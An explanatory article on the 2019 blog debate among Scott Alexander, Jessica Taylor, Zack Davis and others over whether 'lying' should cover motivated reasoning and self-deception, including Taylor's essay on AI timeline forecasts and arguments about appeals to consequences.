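# "Against Lie Inflation": should "lying" include motivated reasoning?

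## The 2019 dispute that led to the post

"Against Lie Inflation" is a blog post that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on 16 July 2019. Alexander asked people to reserve the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows are false, and not to extend it to sincere statements that came from biased beliefs. He was responding to Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, who five days earlier had called forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon a lie and a scam, while adding that she did not think most of the people involved were lying consciously. About ten bloggers joined the wider dispute that summer, arguing over what someone must have done to deserve the accusation of lying, and whether the word's effect on conversation is a legitimate basis for deciding that.

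### The people and the two websites

Slate Star Codex was Alexander's own blog, on medicine, politics and errors in reasoning. LessWrong is a group forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its members often call themselves rationalists, and many of them worry that advanced AI will be dangerous. The two readerships overlapped less than outsiders supposed. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released as audio on 5 July, Alexander noted that only 13 percent of his blog's commenters identified as rationalists. So when he moved the argument from the forum to his blog, he was addressing readers who presumably used "lie" in its ordinary sense.

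Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. She wrote on her own blog and copied her posts to LessWrong. Her closest ally in the dispute was Ben Hoffman, who posts there as Benquo. Hoffman had already used pyramid and Ponzi schemes as a model for how the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity by evidence, builds trust in itself. Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about the philosophy of categories, joined in and that October published a detailed reply to Alexander. Raymond Arnold, or Raemon, helps run LessWrong. He thought his friends were using "lie" wrongly but had noticed something real.

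### Lying, motivated reasoning and self-deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one, from the philosopher Isenberg in 1973, is making a statement one does not believe with the intention that someone else will believe it. The dictionary definition adds that the statement must be false, which excludes cases where a would-be liar accidentally says something true. Both definitions require an intention to mislead. The narrow definition, which Alexander calls the restricted one, is close to both. It defines lying as saying what one knows or believes to be false, with intent to deceive.

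A man selling his car tells a buyer that the gearbox is fine. If a mechanic told him last week that it is about to fail, and he believed the mechanic, he is lying in the narrow sense. Suppose instead that he has heard a grinding noise and put it down to the cold weather. He believes this explanation, though he would have found it less convincing if he were buying the car. This is motivated reasoning. He holds the belief partly because it is convenient, but doesn't notice that this is why. If the noise has gone on for months, and he turns up the radio and keeps putting off the inspection, he is deceiving himself by staying unaware of something he has the evidence to know.

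The buyer ends up with the same bad gearbox each time. A wide definition of lying, which Alexander calls "expanded", would also include misleading statements that come from unconscious bias, so it could count the seller who blamed the weather as a liar. The narrow definition would not, though that doesn't make him blameless.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match human abilities across the board, a level called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In a post of 11 July 2019, Taylor discussed why these timelines might be too short. The post opened with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's had called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor found the remark refreshing.

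She then argued that forecasts of imminent AI attract funding whether or not the evidence supports them. A project leader who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away, and the project went on to receive roughly 400 million euros from the European Union.

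Fear of a rival can justify spending just as hope can, and Taylor gave two precedents from the Cold War era. One was the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped to justify building more American ones. The other was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1982 government programme to develop artificial intelligence using massively parallel computers. It fell far short of its aims, but while it lasted, Western advocates of AI could point to a Japanese lead as a reason to spend more at home.

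Her next piece of evidence was the way AI researchers treat critics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long argued that deep learning (the technique behind most recent AI) could not by itself produce reasoning, had posted on Twitter that a leading researcher was now saying much the same as he had since 2012. Taylor examined the assumptions behind the hostile replies and concluded that the field put pressure on people who voiced doubts in public. This was the weakest part of the post. One of the researchers she quoted politely replied that she had left out some context, and she added a note linking to his response. Another commenter observed that people may have objected to Marcus's tweet because he seemed to be claiming credit for saying it first, which has little to do with whether AGI is near.

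Readers also disputed the direction of the bias. One reader argued that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers because researchers remembered earlier collapses in funding and feared another if the hype burst. He listed prominent people who had called AGI distant, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks. Taylor accepted that pressure towards the mainstream view exists and said that one could model it alongside the pressures she had described.

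She closed by saying that she was not certain AGI was more than twenty years off, and that she was not claiming most of what was going on was conscious lying. She thought most of it was deception that people hide from their own attention, such as motivated reasoning. A few lines later she wrote that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and she called it a major one because a survey had found that 73 percent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

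The two statements can be reconciled, because a falsehood can circulate and people can profit from it without anyone involved knowing that it is false. But a reader who takes "lie" in the narrow sense will expect that someone knowingly said something false, and Taylor had just said that for the most part nobody had.

### Alexander's comment and Taylor's reply

Alexander commented on LessWrong the same day. He wrote that he was wary of applying words like "lie" and "scam" to "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then retreated to saying that she probably had some bias, like everyone. He thought she was making that switch throughout the post, which amounts to accusing her of equivocation, or using one word in two senses so that evidence for the milder sense seems to prove the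 harsher one.

His other main objection was that biases exist on every side of most questions, and he thought one could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. If he called the Democratic Party a lying scam because advertising and family habit lead many people to support it, without asking whether the same was true of Republicans, he would hardly have analysed anything. Evidence that would turn up whether or not a claim is true should not make anyone more confident in the claim, and he thought words like "scam", "lie" and "dupe" were too strong for such evidence.

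Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying. She said that courts do not dismiss a case because someone could argue the opposite; they hear it and find out which case is stronger. This is a fair defence of writing about one set of pressures at a time, but it doesn't fully justify her title. Calling short timelines a scam implies that the pressures towards them outweigh the pressures against them, and she had not compared the two.

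Taylor's reply about the word itself used the example of Bernie Madoff, the financier who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. She did not know how far Madoff had been conscious of lying, but she did know that he had run a pyramid scheme, and she held that such dynamics operate "regardless of how conscious they are", often by keeping things unconscious. Madoff is an awkward example, since he told the court when he pleaded guilty in 2009 that he had known he was committing a crime. Another commenter suggested a better one, Charles Ponzi, who began with a plausible trading idea. By the time he found out that it could not work, he may have been in too deep and desperate to believe he could still repay everyone. The Ponzi case supports Taylor's claim that a scheme can ruin people whatever its operator believes, but she and Alexander disagreed about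 whether such an operator is a *liar*.

Alexander replied that the disagreement seemed deep and that he would give his opinion in a full post sometime. He published "Against Lie Inflation" five days later. It left out the question of which way the forecasts lean and addressed only the word, arguing that a wide definition would leave "lie" with too little meaning and make people angrier. In a companion piece, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released on 21 July, he argued that accusations of bias also tend to be unproductive, because everyone is biased all the time. Replacing "lie" with "bias" throughout would therefore not have made Taylor's post acceptable to him. By 5 August he could mention "Against Lie Inflation" by its title alone in Slate Star Codex's *Links 8/19* (2019).

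### The argument already under way

Alexander's comment began by referring to discussions under earlier LessWrong posts, and the quarrel was indeed older than Taylor's essay.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger in the group, publishes "Everybody Knows" |
| 3 July | Hoffman publishes "Blatant lies are the best kind!" |
| 8 July | Arnold posts on people who say "lie" when they mean rationalizing |
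| 11 July | Taylor publishes "The AI Timelines Scam"; Alexander comments |
| 16 July | Alexander publishes "Against Lie Inflation" |
| 18 July | Taylor publishes a dialogue on appeals to consequences |
| 14 August | Arnold posts a summary of the wider debate |
| October | Davis publishes his reply to Alexander |

Arnold's post of 8 July came out of a conversation in which a friend insisted that a woman had "blatantly lied", though as far as Arnold could tell, she believed what she said. He wished English had an equally forceful word for important cases of rationalizing. In a comment, Hoffman doubted that sounding alarms about individuals was the right response. Hoffman's *Monthly Archives* for July 2019 preserve the comment as a post on alarm fatigue.

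Much of the debate took place in private, through emails, shared documents and in-person conversations. Arnold, writing as Raemon, summarized parts of it in *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata* (2019), where he named nine participants, including himself, and listed "what is reasonable to call 'lying'" as one of several topics. Another was how to deal with deceptive patterns in public discussion. Arnold wanted people to hold accusations to a high standard, while Hoffman wanted criticism to face no higher standard than praise. According to the *Partial summary*, Hoffman feared losing the ability to say, and be heard saying, that the process behind an opinion is untrustworthy, which is a different complaint from saying that the opinion is false. When he tried to say this, people suggested gentler wordings that left out the substance of what he meant. Arnold replied that this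 ability did not exist in public at the time, because many people would hear the criticism as an attack whatever its author intended.

The billions of dollars at stake sharpened the dispute. Arnold thought that with so much money involved, the forum could no longer rely on the habits of its early days. Taylor drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the money made people more likely to obscure things and made it more important for somebody to say so openly. Her essay on timelines applied that view to a particular case, which partly explains why she used such harsh words for conduct she did not think was mostly conscious.

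### How the forecasts have fared

Events since 2019 have supported the people Taylor criticised more than their critics. One participant in the original thread had expected the public mood to turn against AI and research funding to dry up, but wrote six years later that "I was way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. This commenter now thought the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives, though some had made bad arguments. The forecasts of AGI itself cannot be checked yet, because the ten years in the executives' survey run until 2029. But short timelines have become more widely accepted, even among people who used to doubt them. Geoffrey Hinton, whom the commenter in 2019 had listed among the prominent doubters, told CBS News in March 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might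 take 20 or less.

None of this shows whether the forecasters of 2019 were honest, because honesty depends on whether a statement matched what the speaker believed at the time. If the man selling his car thought the gearbox was about to fail, he set out to deceive the buyer, and on Isenberg's definition he lied, even if the gearbox runs for another ten years. In the same way, a founder who privately expected AGI in fifty years and told investors ten would have been dishonest even if it arrived in nine. Somebody who sincerely said ten and was wrong would have made a mistake, perhaps a biased one. A long run of misses, all in the direction that brings in money, would be some evidence that something was biasing the forecasts. It would not show whether the forecasters knew, since a liar and a self-deceiver can make exactly the same forecasts.

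## Does a wide definition make the word useless?

"Against Lie Inflation" opens with an example about the word "abuse". In the opening, which Play Podcasts reproduces, Alexander recalls a friend confessing that she had abused her boyfriend. This shocked him, because she was one of the gentlest people he knew, so he asked for details. She had sometimes cried when her boyfriend refused her a favour, because she was sad and not to manipulate him. But she defined abuse as "something that makes your partner feel bad about setting boundaries", and her crying had made her boyfriend feel guilty about saying no.

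Alexander thought this was a bad definition, but his bigger objection was that by this standard everyone has committed abuse. He imagined his friend replying that standards should rise. A thousand years ago, the friend might say, people didn't call it abuse when a man beat his wife, as long as he didn't maim her, and perhaps the definition should keep widening until it covers nearly everybody.

Applied to lying, his objection runs as follows:

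1. Everyone holds some beliefs because of bias, and tells other people about them.
2. If "lying" includes honest reports of biased beliefs, everyone is a liar.
3. A word that fits everyone tells us nothing about anyone.
4. If "lying" includes only the worst cases of bias, there is no clear point at which those begin, and people will draw the line so that it condemns their opponents and spares their friends.

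### Does the word fit everyone?

*Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander's companion piece on accusations of bias, defends the claim that everyone is biased. A critic who is free to invent biases on the spot can find one behind any opinion. For example, a critic could dismiss Alexander as a conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or as a liberal because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. The critic could also attribute support for colonising the Moon to watching too much science fiction, and opposition to a dislike of technology.

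The same piece lists cases where Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a bias. One is when the listener might not know about it, for example when a drug's manufacturer ran the study showing that the drug works. Another is when someone can measure the bias, for example by finding that 90 percent of social scientists are registered Democrats. A third is when a less biased source is available, such as a laboratory with no ties to the drug industry. In all of these cases the accusation distinguishes some sources from others, so it is useful even though every source has some bias.

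Davis, in his October reply, fully accepted that a word has to exclude something. "Kevin lied" means something only if Kevin could have acted in ways that weren't lying. Quillette's *The Boy Who Inflated the Concept of Wolf* (2019) describes the same problem with a title in colonial Burma. British officials demanded that their subjects address them as "Thakin", a title of respect. The Burmese began calling everyone Thakin, and the title lost its significance.

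But Davis denied that Taylor had done this to "lie". Taylor was using a broader sense of the word than Alexander, and had never said that everything was lying. Alexander came close to granting this in his answer to Davis. He distinguished intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty, and said that Taylor wanted one word for both kinds of deception. Complete honesty would still not count as lying. The car seller from earlier would be completely honest if he told the buyer about the grinding noise and admitted that he didn't know the cause.

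The argument also fails to separate how many people have lied from how many statements are lies. Nearly everyone has told a lie even in the narrow sense, and Alexander said he could remember one of his own that he was particularly ashamed of. Yet "He lied about the gearbox" is still useful to know if you are about to buy the car. A definition can therefore be useful even if everyone has lied at least once by its standard. The serious problem would be a definition that covered most of what people say, as one that counted every trace of bias probably would.

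### Who would draw the line?

Alexander guessed that if the definition were narrowed to count only egregious bias as lying, people would put the boundary "in a place drawn by bias and motivated reasoning". They would call their opponents liars and their friends "decent people with ordinary human failings".

His *Caution On Bias Arguments* gives some evidence for this. It describes a study in which experimenters showed partisans a video about the Israel-Palestine conflict that was meant to be neutral. Pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought it favoured the other side. If people perceive bias this unevenly, they will probably apply a term of blame that depends on it just as unevenly.

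Davis replied that the two camps can't both be right. If neither is much more honest than the other, then either both are decent people with ordinary failings or both are liars. The first description sounds nicer, but he didn't think that was a reason to believe it. This is good advice for anyone trying to use the word carefully, but it doesn't answer Alexander. He was predicting how most people would use the word, and most people won't stop favouring their friends because someone points out the inconsistency.

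A better reply is that the narrow definition has a similar problem. To call someone a liar in the narrow sense, you have to judge what he knew, and you can't observe that directly. The seller's friends and the buyer's friends will disagree about whether he understood what the mechanic told him. The narrow definition does have one advantage, which is that evidence can sometimes settle the question. The mechanic may have kept a copy of a written warning, or the seller may have texted his brother that he needed to get rid of the car before the gearbox failed. It is much harder to imagine a document proving that the seller's reluctance to think about a noise was bad enough to count as lying.

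Supporters of a wider category can make it easier to apply by saying what to look for. One commenter in the LessWrong discussions suggested resistance to correction. If you say that 57 is prime, someone points out that it is 3 times 19, and you say "oops", you made a simple mistake. If you had the knowledge to get something right, misled people anyway and then resisted correction, the commenter would call that deceptive, while conceding that "lying" might be the wrong word. Other people can at least observe this resistance, but people also resist corrections they sincerely think are wrong, so the test still requires judgement.

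### Alfour's definition

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about honesty in the public debate over AI, offered a much wider definition in November 2023. He says people lie when they communicate something that predictably makes others more wrong, either about the world or about what the speaker believes. This includes omissions and misdirection, and people can do it by accident. He once worked with someone who missed five self-assigned deadlines in a row and promised each time that the new one was certain. Alfour calls the fifth promise a lie, because anyone who has missed four deadlines should know not to be so confident. He admits that this usage is unusual and that most people would say "bullshit" instead.

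Even under Alfour's definition, many false statements are not lies, because it leaves out people who mislead others in a way that nobody could have foreseen. If a mechanic inspects a gearbox, misses a hidden crack and tells the seller that it is sound, the seller isn't lying when he repeats this to the buyer, though he probably is lying if he blames months of grinding on the cold weather.

Alfour's definition of "liar" leaves out far fewer people. He says that everyone lies, and he reserves "liar" for someone who lies in a predictable pattern, often limited to one topic or one job. But he also thinks that honest people fall into such patterns when they join groups that have ready answers to every criticism. They find the answers convincing, repeat them, and end up spreading whatever is convenient for the group. He accepts that this is true of any group, not just cults and extremists. If so,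 "liar" would describe honest members of most groups whenever they discuss what the group cares about, which is close to the result Alexander feared.

A commenter on Alfour's essay asked who must be able to predict that a statement will mislead. If it is the speaker, at the time of speaking, then nobody can lie by accident. If it is the listeners, they will discount the statement and won't be misled. If it is someone who knows the true state of the world, nobody can apply the definition in practice. The commenter's most workable suggestion was to ask what the speaker's peers would expect the speaker to know, though this makes the definition rather subjective.

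*A criteron for deception*, a LessWrong post with a similar approach, defines deception as "misinformation on expectation", which roughly means that it leaves the listener worse informed on average. Its example is a person who isn't busy and doesn't want to falsely claim to be, but who makes a big deal out of some minor errand to seem busy. Because the post calls this deception, a reader can agree that the person was dishonest and still keep "lie" for something narrower.

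### How much information the word carries

Information theory offers a rough way to compare wide and narrow definitions. Suppose you already know that a statement was misleading, and you ask whether it was also a lie. If a proportion *p* of misleading statements count as lies, the average information in a correct answer, measured in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

One bit is the amount you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. The percentages below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

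| Misleading statements that count as lies | Information in "it was a lie" | Information in "it wasn't a lie" | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

If every misleading statement were a lie, the average would be zero, as Alexander's argument requires. But the average is also low when almost nothing counts as a lie. With the 1 percent definition, the answer is "it wasn't a lie" 99 times out of 100, and you could have guessed that without asking. Even the 95 percent definition has a higher average.

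Alexander could fairly respond that he cares about how informative the accusation is, not how informative the label is on average. If 95 percent of misleading statements are lies, calling one a lie adds almost nothing, whereas under the 1 percent definition it adds a lot. Average information also doesn't show whether a distinction is worth making. Knowing whether someone spoke on an odd or even date provides about one bit but doesn't help you decide whom to trust.

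### What the narrow definition leaves out

Alexander's later writing is a good test of how much a narrow definition can tell us. More than three years after "Against Lie Inflation", he argued that the media very rarely lie. He thought that news outlets often mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context, but seldom make things up. He said this of both the *New York Times* and Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy site. Many readers disagreed and sent him counterexamples, which he answered in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media*.

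Several readers brought up an Infowars story claiming that, according to the FBI, nobody had died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. Alexander found that the FBI's crime statistics did list no murders in the town that year, probably because the figures came from local police, while state police had investigated the shooting. He called the coverage "deceptive and repugnant", but he didn't think Infowars had made up a fact.

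Alexander treated a story about COVID vaccines in the same way. It cited a real poll in which 7.9 percent of people said the vaccine had killed someone in their household, while 3.5 percent said COVID had. He thought people must have misunderstood the question, because the result implied several million deaths that doctors and morgues had not noticed. A reader also mentioned the *New York Times*'s report on an Iraqi defector who claimed to have worked on secret weapons facilities. A later article suggested that the defector had been lying, but the newspaper had accurately reported what he said.

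One reader objected that Alexander had looked at Infowars only after a $965 million defamation verdict over its claims about Sandy Hook, when Infowars had good reason to be more careful. Others then sent him older articles, and he reached the same conclusion about those. Another critic argued that the media lie constantly but have "evolved to lie in ways that they won't be punished for". Someone replied that this critic and Alexander disagreed only about words, since the critic called any kind of dishonesty a lie and Alexander did not.

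That is mostly right, but Alexander had also changed his test. In 2019 he said that a lie was a statement the speaker knows is false. Here he mainly asked whether an outlet had made something up. A writer who privately believed that children had died at Sandy Hook, and who told readers that nobody had, would be lying in the narrow 2019 sense even if the FBI table was real. To rule that out, Alexander would have needed evidence of what the writers believed, which a genuine table doesn't provide.

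If he is right that both the *New York Times* and Infowars very rarely lie, then learning that an outlet hasn't lied is almost no help in choosing between them, much as in the 1 percent row of the table. He still drew a useful conclusion from this claim. Censors can't get rid of misinformation just by banning false statements. They also have to judge which true facts matter and which sources are reliable, and those judgements are subjective. The narrow definition helped him make this point, but only because he was also willing to use words like "deceptive".

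Davis had already argued that people can mislead others as much as they like without lying. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (December 2019), he criticised Yudkowsky's recommended rule of never saying anything literally false. Davis pointed out that the rule could require a statement to be true in the sense the audience will take it, which is difficult to check, or only to be true on some possible reading, which rules out very little.

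Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The State Science Institute, a government body, wants to discredit a new alloy because its own metallurgists didn't invent it. It announces that a sudden fissure may appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely discount some unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who has to write this statement. The laboratory results are excellent, but his boss expects a damaging report. He checks whether each sentence is literally true, and each one is, but the public will conclude that the metal is dangerous.

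Neither definition in the dispute over Taylor's post makes this scientist a liar. He knows his report will mislead people, but he never says anything he believes to be false, so he isn't lying in the narrow sense. Adding unconscious bias to the definition wouldn't include him either, because he has seen the results and isn't deceiving himself about the metal. To include him, a definition would have to drop the requirement that a liar says something false, as Alfour's does.

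Davis worried that a strict rule against lying might even train people to mislead in other ways. He compared such a rule to forbidding an AI that maximises happiness from giving people heroin, which would lead it to give them cocaine instead. But he conceded that an enemy who can only use damaging truths is more constrained than one who can also make things up. If that is right, knowing that a person never lies has some value, even when you don't otherwise trust them.

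### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of words for harmful things. He discussed abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Some had spread to milder cases, and some to different kinds of case, as when "abuse" came to include neglect. Alexander's friend had used "abuse" for something much milder than most people mean by it. Calling self-deceived people liars is more like the extension to neglect. The seller who blames the weather may do as much harm as one who knows the gearbox is failing, but his beliefs are different.

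Prospect's *We shouldn't overuse the term liar* argues, much as Alexander does, that "liar" loses its force when people apply it to everyone who is wrong. It adds that we lose the words to distinguish exceptional wrongdoing from ordinary error. But widening a word can also correct a mistake. In a hypothetical society described in Quillette, only killing a noble counts as "murder" until reformers start using the word for killing peasants too. The old definition excluded peasants for no good reason, and the new one doesn't make killing a noble any less serious. People who want to widen "lie" would need to argue that whether the speaker knows a claim is false is a similarly poor basis for a distinction, which is much less obvious.

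In August 2019 Alexander linked on Slate Star Codex to a psychology paper that somebody had described as the "scientific-study version" of his post. The 2018 paper, by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, reported how people's judgements change when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. The researchers showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, that share fell to 6 percent, and as blue dots became rarer, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People did this even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to stay consistent.

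The researchers found the same pattern with less trivial judgements. Participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Similarly, if outright lies became rare in a community, people might start to call something a lie that they would once have called spin, without realising that their standard had changed.

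But the experiments didn't test judgements of honesty, and there is no particular reason to think that lying had become rarer among the people arguing in 2019. The participants also didn't intend to shift their categories, whereas Taylor chose to use strong words for conduct that she said was mostly not conscious lying, and she defended the choice when Alexander objected. The experiments can't show whether someone who widens a category on purpose has good reasons. Levari and colleagues thought that some shifts were sensible. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper should start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

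## Can a definition be rejected for its effects?

Alexander also objected to the wide definition because of how people would react to it. He expected that someone willing to listen to a suggestion of bias would get angry at the word "liar" and defend himself instead of listening. If everyone adopted the wide definition, people would have the same disagreements over the same evidence, but with more anger.

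Alexander also thought the broader definition would invite a motte-and-bailey, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's term for acting as if you have proved a strong claim, but defending only a weaker one when challenged. A critic would prove that someone was biased, which is usually easy, and then get everyone to treat that person as a liar. In a comment to Davis, Alexander gave an exaggerated example. If you define "murderer" as someone who drinks Coke, you can show that Alice drinks Coke, call her a murderer, and remind everyone that murderers deserve punishment.

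People can do this without meaning to. In his post of 8 July, Arnold wrote more about the friend who had complained of a blatant lie, whom he calls Bob. Bob was frustrated that nobody seemed to care about it. Arnold compared the woman's statement to saying that minimum wages obviously help low-paid workers, which someone might sincerely believe depending on which papers they had read first. Bob agreed that it was motivated reasoning and not a lie, but went straight back to complaining about everyone who had let it pass, as agitated as when he had called it a lie. Arnold asked him to stop and let the concession change how he felt about those people, and Bob took a minute to do so.

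### Davis's objection

In his October reply, Davis called Alexander's argument an appeal to consequences, which is an argument for or against a claim based on the effects of accepting it. He said we need accurate descriptions of the world to improve it, so we shouldn't make them less accurate to get a nicer result. If the word "liar" will enrage someone, that may be a reason not to say it to him, but it isn't evidence about whether his conduct belongs in the same category as other lies. Davis added in the comments that making people angry was not one of the "37 Ways Words Can Be Wrong", a list Yudkowsky had written years before.

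Davis answered that equivocation can protect guilty people as well as condemn innocent ones. His example came from Ruby Bloom, another member of the forum, who had worked at a company where staff routinely misled clients. When clients asked about a feature, staff said that it existed and that several other clients were using it, though nobody had built it or even asked the engineers about it. They invited clients to join an "existing beta program" that had no members. When Bloom objected, someone explained that no client wants to be the first. Another time, the staff denied ever lying. Bloom suspected that they never thought of it as lying, even though they kept track of which story they had told to whom.

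Alexander replied that he didn't see how the example was relevant, and he had a point, because Bloom's colleagues knew that the features didn't exist and so were lying even in the narrow sense. But the example does show how the narrow definition can help a liar, who can say that he got carried away and leave his accusers to prove what he knew. A comment under Arnold's post, *Attempting to answer more concretely and principled-ly about what makes sense*, supported using different words for lies and motivated reasoning, but conceded that liars have an incentive to pass as merely biased. The risk with a wide definition is that equivocation gets biased people punished as liars. Davis showed that both risks exist, but not which is larger.

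### Words as a design problem

Alexander also rejected the charge of a fallacy. He said that appealing to consequences is a mistake when the question is what the world is like, but is the normal way to decide what to do. If you want to build a house on a cliff, "it might fall down" is a good objection. If you want a new programming language to require a semicolon at the end of every line, a good objection is that people will forget the semicolons and their programs will crash.

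He thought definitions were partly like this. The world limits which categories are useful but leaves some choices open, and he saw no way to settle those except by their consequences. He expected everyone, including himself, to misuse words by accident, so he wanted a language that "fails gracefully" when they do. He thought equivocation becomes dangerous when someone uses a word against its common meaning, because listeners will keep reacting to the common meaning.

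This argument depends on what most people mean by "liar". Alexander thought they meant someone who deceives intentionally, and suggested that the side whose definition matched normal usage should win. One of his opponents refused, arguing that ordinary usage can preserve popular confusions, but accepted that it mattered in contexts such as popular news articles. Taylor's post, though not a news article, was public and used "scam" in its title without a special definition.

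Davis didn't object to the semicolon example. He said he wanted to rule out only some appeals to consequences, and he explained why to another commenter. When a group draws a map together or agrees on a language, each member could make the shared map a little less accurate for some private benefit, but if they all do so, the map becomes useless. Each member wants a different private benefit, whereas an accurate map is useful to nearly everyone, so accuracy is the natural thing to agree on.

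Suppose 100 people share a map, and each distortion gives the person who makes it 5 points but takes 1 point from everyone, including that person. Each person then gains a net 4 points by distorting the map, whatever the others do. But if everyone does it once, each person gains 5 points and loses 100.

This is a good argument against letting people redefine words for private advantage. A charity director shouldn't get to define "fraud" so that it excludes whatever charity directors do. But Alexander was proposing to avoid a harm that he thought everyone would suffer, and the commenter made much the same point to Davis. If people usually want different consequences, most appeals to consequences will fail to persuade anyone, but that is no reason to ignore the rare ones where people's interests coincide. Davis conceded that a complete theory would have to take the effects of our own thinking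 into account. He said he objected to people "trying to get away with choosing to be biased".

### "Crime" and "danger"

Commenters tested the two positions on other words. One pointed out that people openly appeal to consequences when they discuss what should be a crime. They say that lying is bad but that making it illegal would be worse, and nobody calls this a fallacy. Another replied that "crime" is a special case, because when a legislature decides something isn't a crime, it stops being one. If we all agree to stop calling the car seller a liar, that doesn't change what he said or knew. The first commenter answered that "crime" is at one end of a spectrum, with the mass of an object at the other and "lying" somewhere in between.

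"Danger" is a closer comparison. Everything is slightly dangerous, and no natural gap separates the things we call dangers from the things we don't. Someone has to choose a threshold, but how dangerous a thing is remains a matter of fact. Davis accepted that his theory couldn't determine where the threshold should be, just as it couldn't determine how many grains of sand make a heap. But he did not think anyone should refuse to call something a danger because the word would frighten people. Their fear might be a reason not to tell them, but changing the definition would leave them just as unsafe and without a word for the danger.

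Most of this applies to lying too. How much the seller suspected about the gearbox is a matter of fact, but someone has to choose how much suspicion makes him a liar. It seems reasonable to consider how buyers will understand the word when making that choice. Ambulance crews and toxicologists set different thresholds for "danger" because they use the word for different purposes, and neither group is falsifying anything. Moving the threshold for lying because sellers dislike being called liars would be the mistake Davis had in mind.

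Taylor had already proposed a rule for separating the two kinds of appeal. In her *dialogue on appeals to consequences*, published two days after Alexander's post, a character called Carter investigates a charity that rescues drowning puppies. The charity claims to have saved 2,170 puppies on a budget of $1.2 million, or $553 per puppy. After talking to former employees, Carter thinks the true number is 138, or about $8,700 per puppy. His friend Quinn tells him it is bad to say so, because donations will fall and more puppies will drown. Quinn adds that the staff would never consciously lie, though they might have engaged in some motivated reasoning, and that calling people dishonest so freely would lead to "an all-out rhetorical war".

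Carter replies that Quinn's argument is circular. Quinn thinks criticism would be harmful because the charity is good, but the criticism casts doubt on whether the charity is good. They eventually agree that people may consider consequences when they set general rules, such as rules protecting privacy, but shouldn't block individual arguments because of their consequences, though anyone may still decide to keep quiet.

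Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, objected in *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) that Taylor had merged two ideas. An appeal to consequences usually means "this would be bad, so it is false", but Quinn mostly means "saying this would be bad, so don't say it". Kaufman also thought the puppy example was too easy, because publicising the charity's real numbers would clearly do good. In a comment on the dialogue, he suggested a harder case in which a researcher runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds more autism in the vaccinated group. He thought she should tell regulators and other scientists and try to fund a larger study, but that going straight to the newspapers could do a lot of harm if her result was a fluke. Taylor replied that she wasn't demanding that everyone announce everything, but she thought the researcher should let the result weaken her own confidence that vaccines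 are safe before working out what would happen if she published it.

Taylor's rule favours Alexander more than she probably intended. A definition that a whole community uses is much more like a general rule than an individual argument. Alexander was asking what people should mean by a word from now on, not telling anyone to ignore evidence about AI timelines because it was upsetting, so Taylor's rule allows him to consider the effects of the definition.

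### Misinformed or upset?

One commenter on Davis's reply distinguished two complaints a critic might make about a choice of words. One is that readers will take the words to mean something broader than the writer would defend. The other is that the words will upset people. Only the first complaint helps clarify what the writer is claiming.

Alexander's equivocation argument is a complaint of the first kind, and it largely survives Davis's objection. If you want potato crisps from a British friend, you ask for "crisps" even if you normally call them "chips". You choose the word for its effect, which is that your friend understands you. Arnold took a similar view in the *Partial summary*, where he defined clarity by what people understand rather than what the speaker says. Alfour's *on lies and liars* illustrates the difference. When he calls someone a liar, readers who know his definition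 get a useful warning, but others will probably hear an accusation of deliberate dishonesty.

The anger argument is harder to classify, because angry people often stop listening and so end up misinformed. It helps to ask what they are angry about. Suppose the buyer calls the car seller a liar, then explains that she only means he had good reason to worry about the noise and didn't look into it. If he calms down, he was angry about an accusation she didn't mean to make, so the word misinformed him. If he is still furious, he objects to what she actually meant, and a gentler word would help only if it stopped him from noticing the criticism. Hoffman complained about gentler wordings for this reason.

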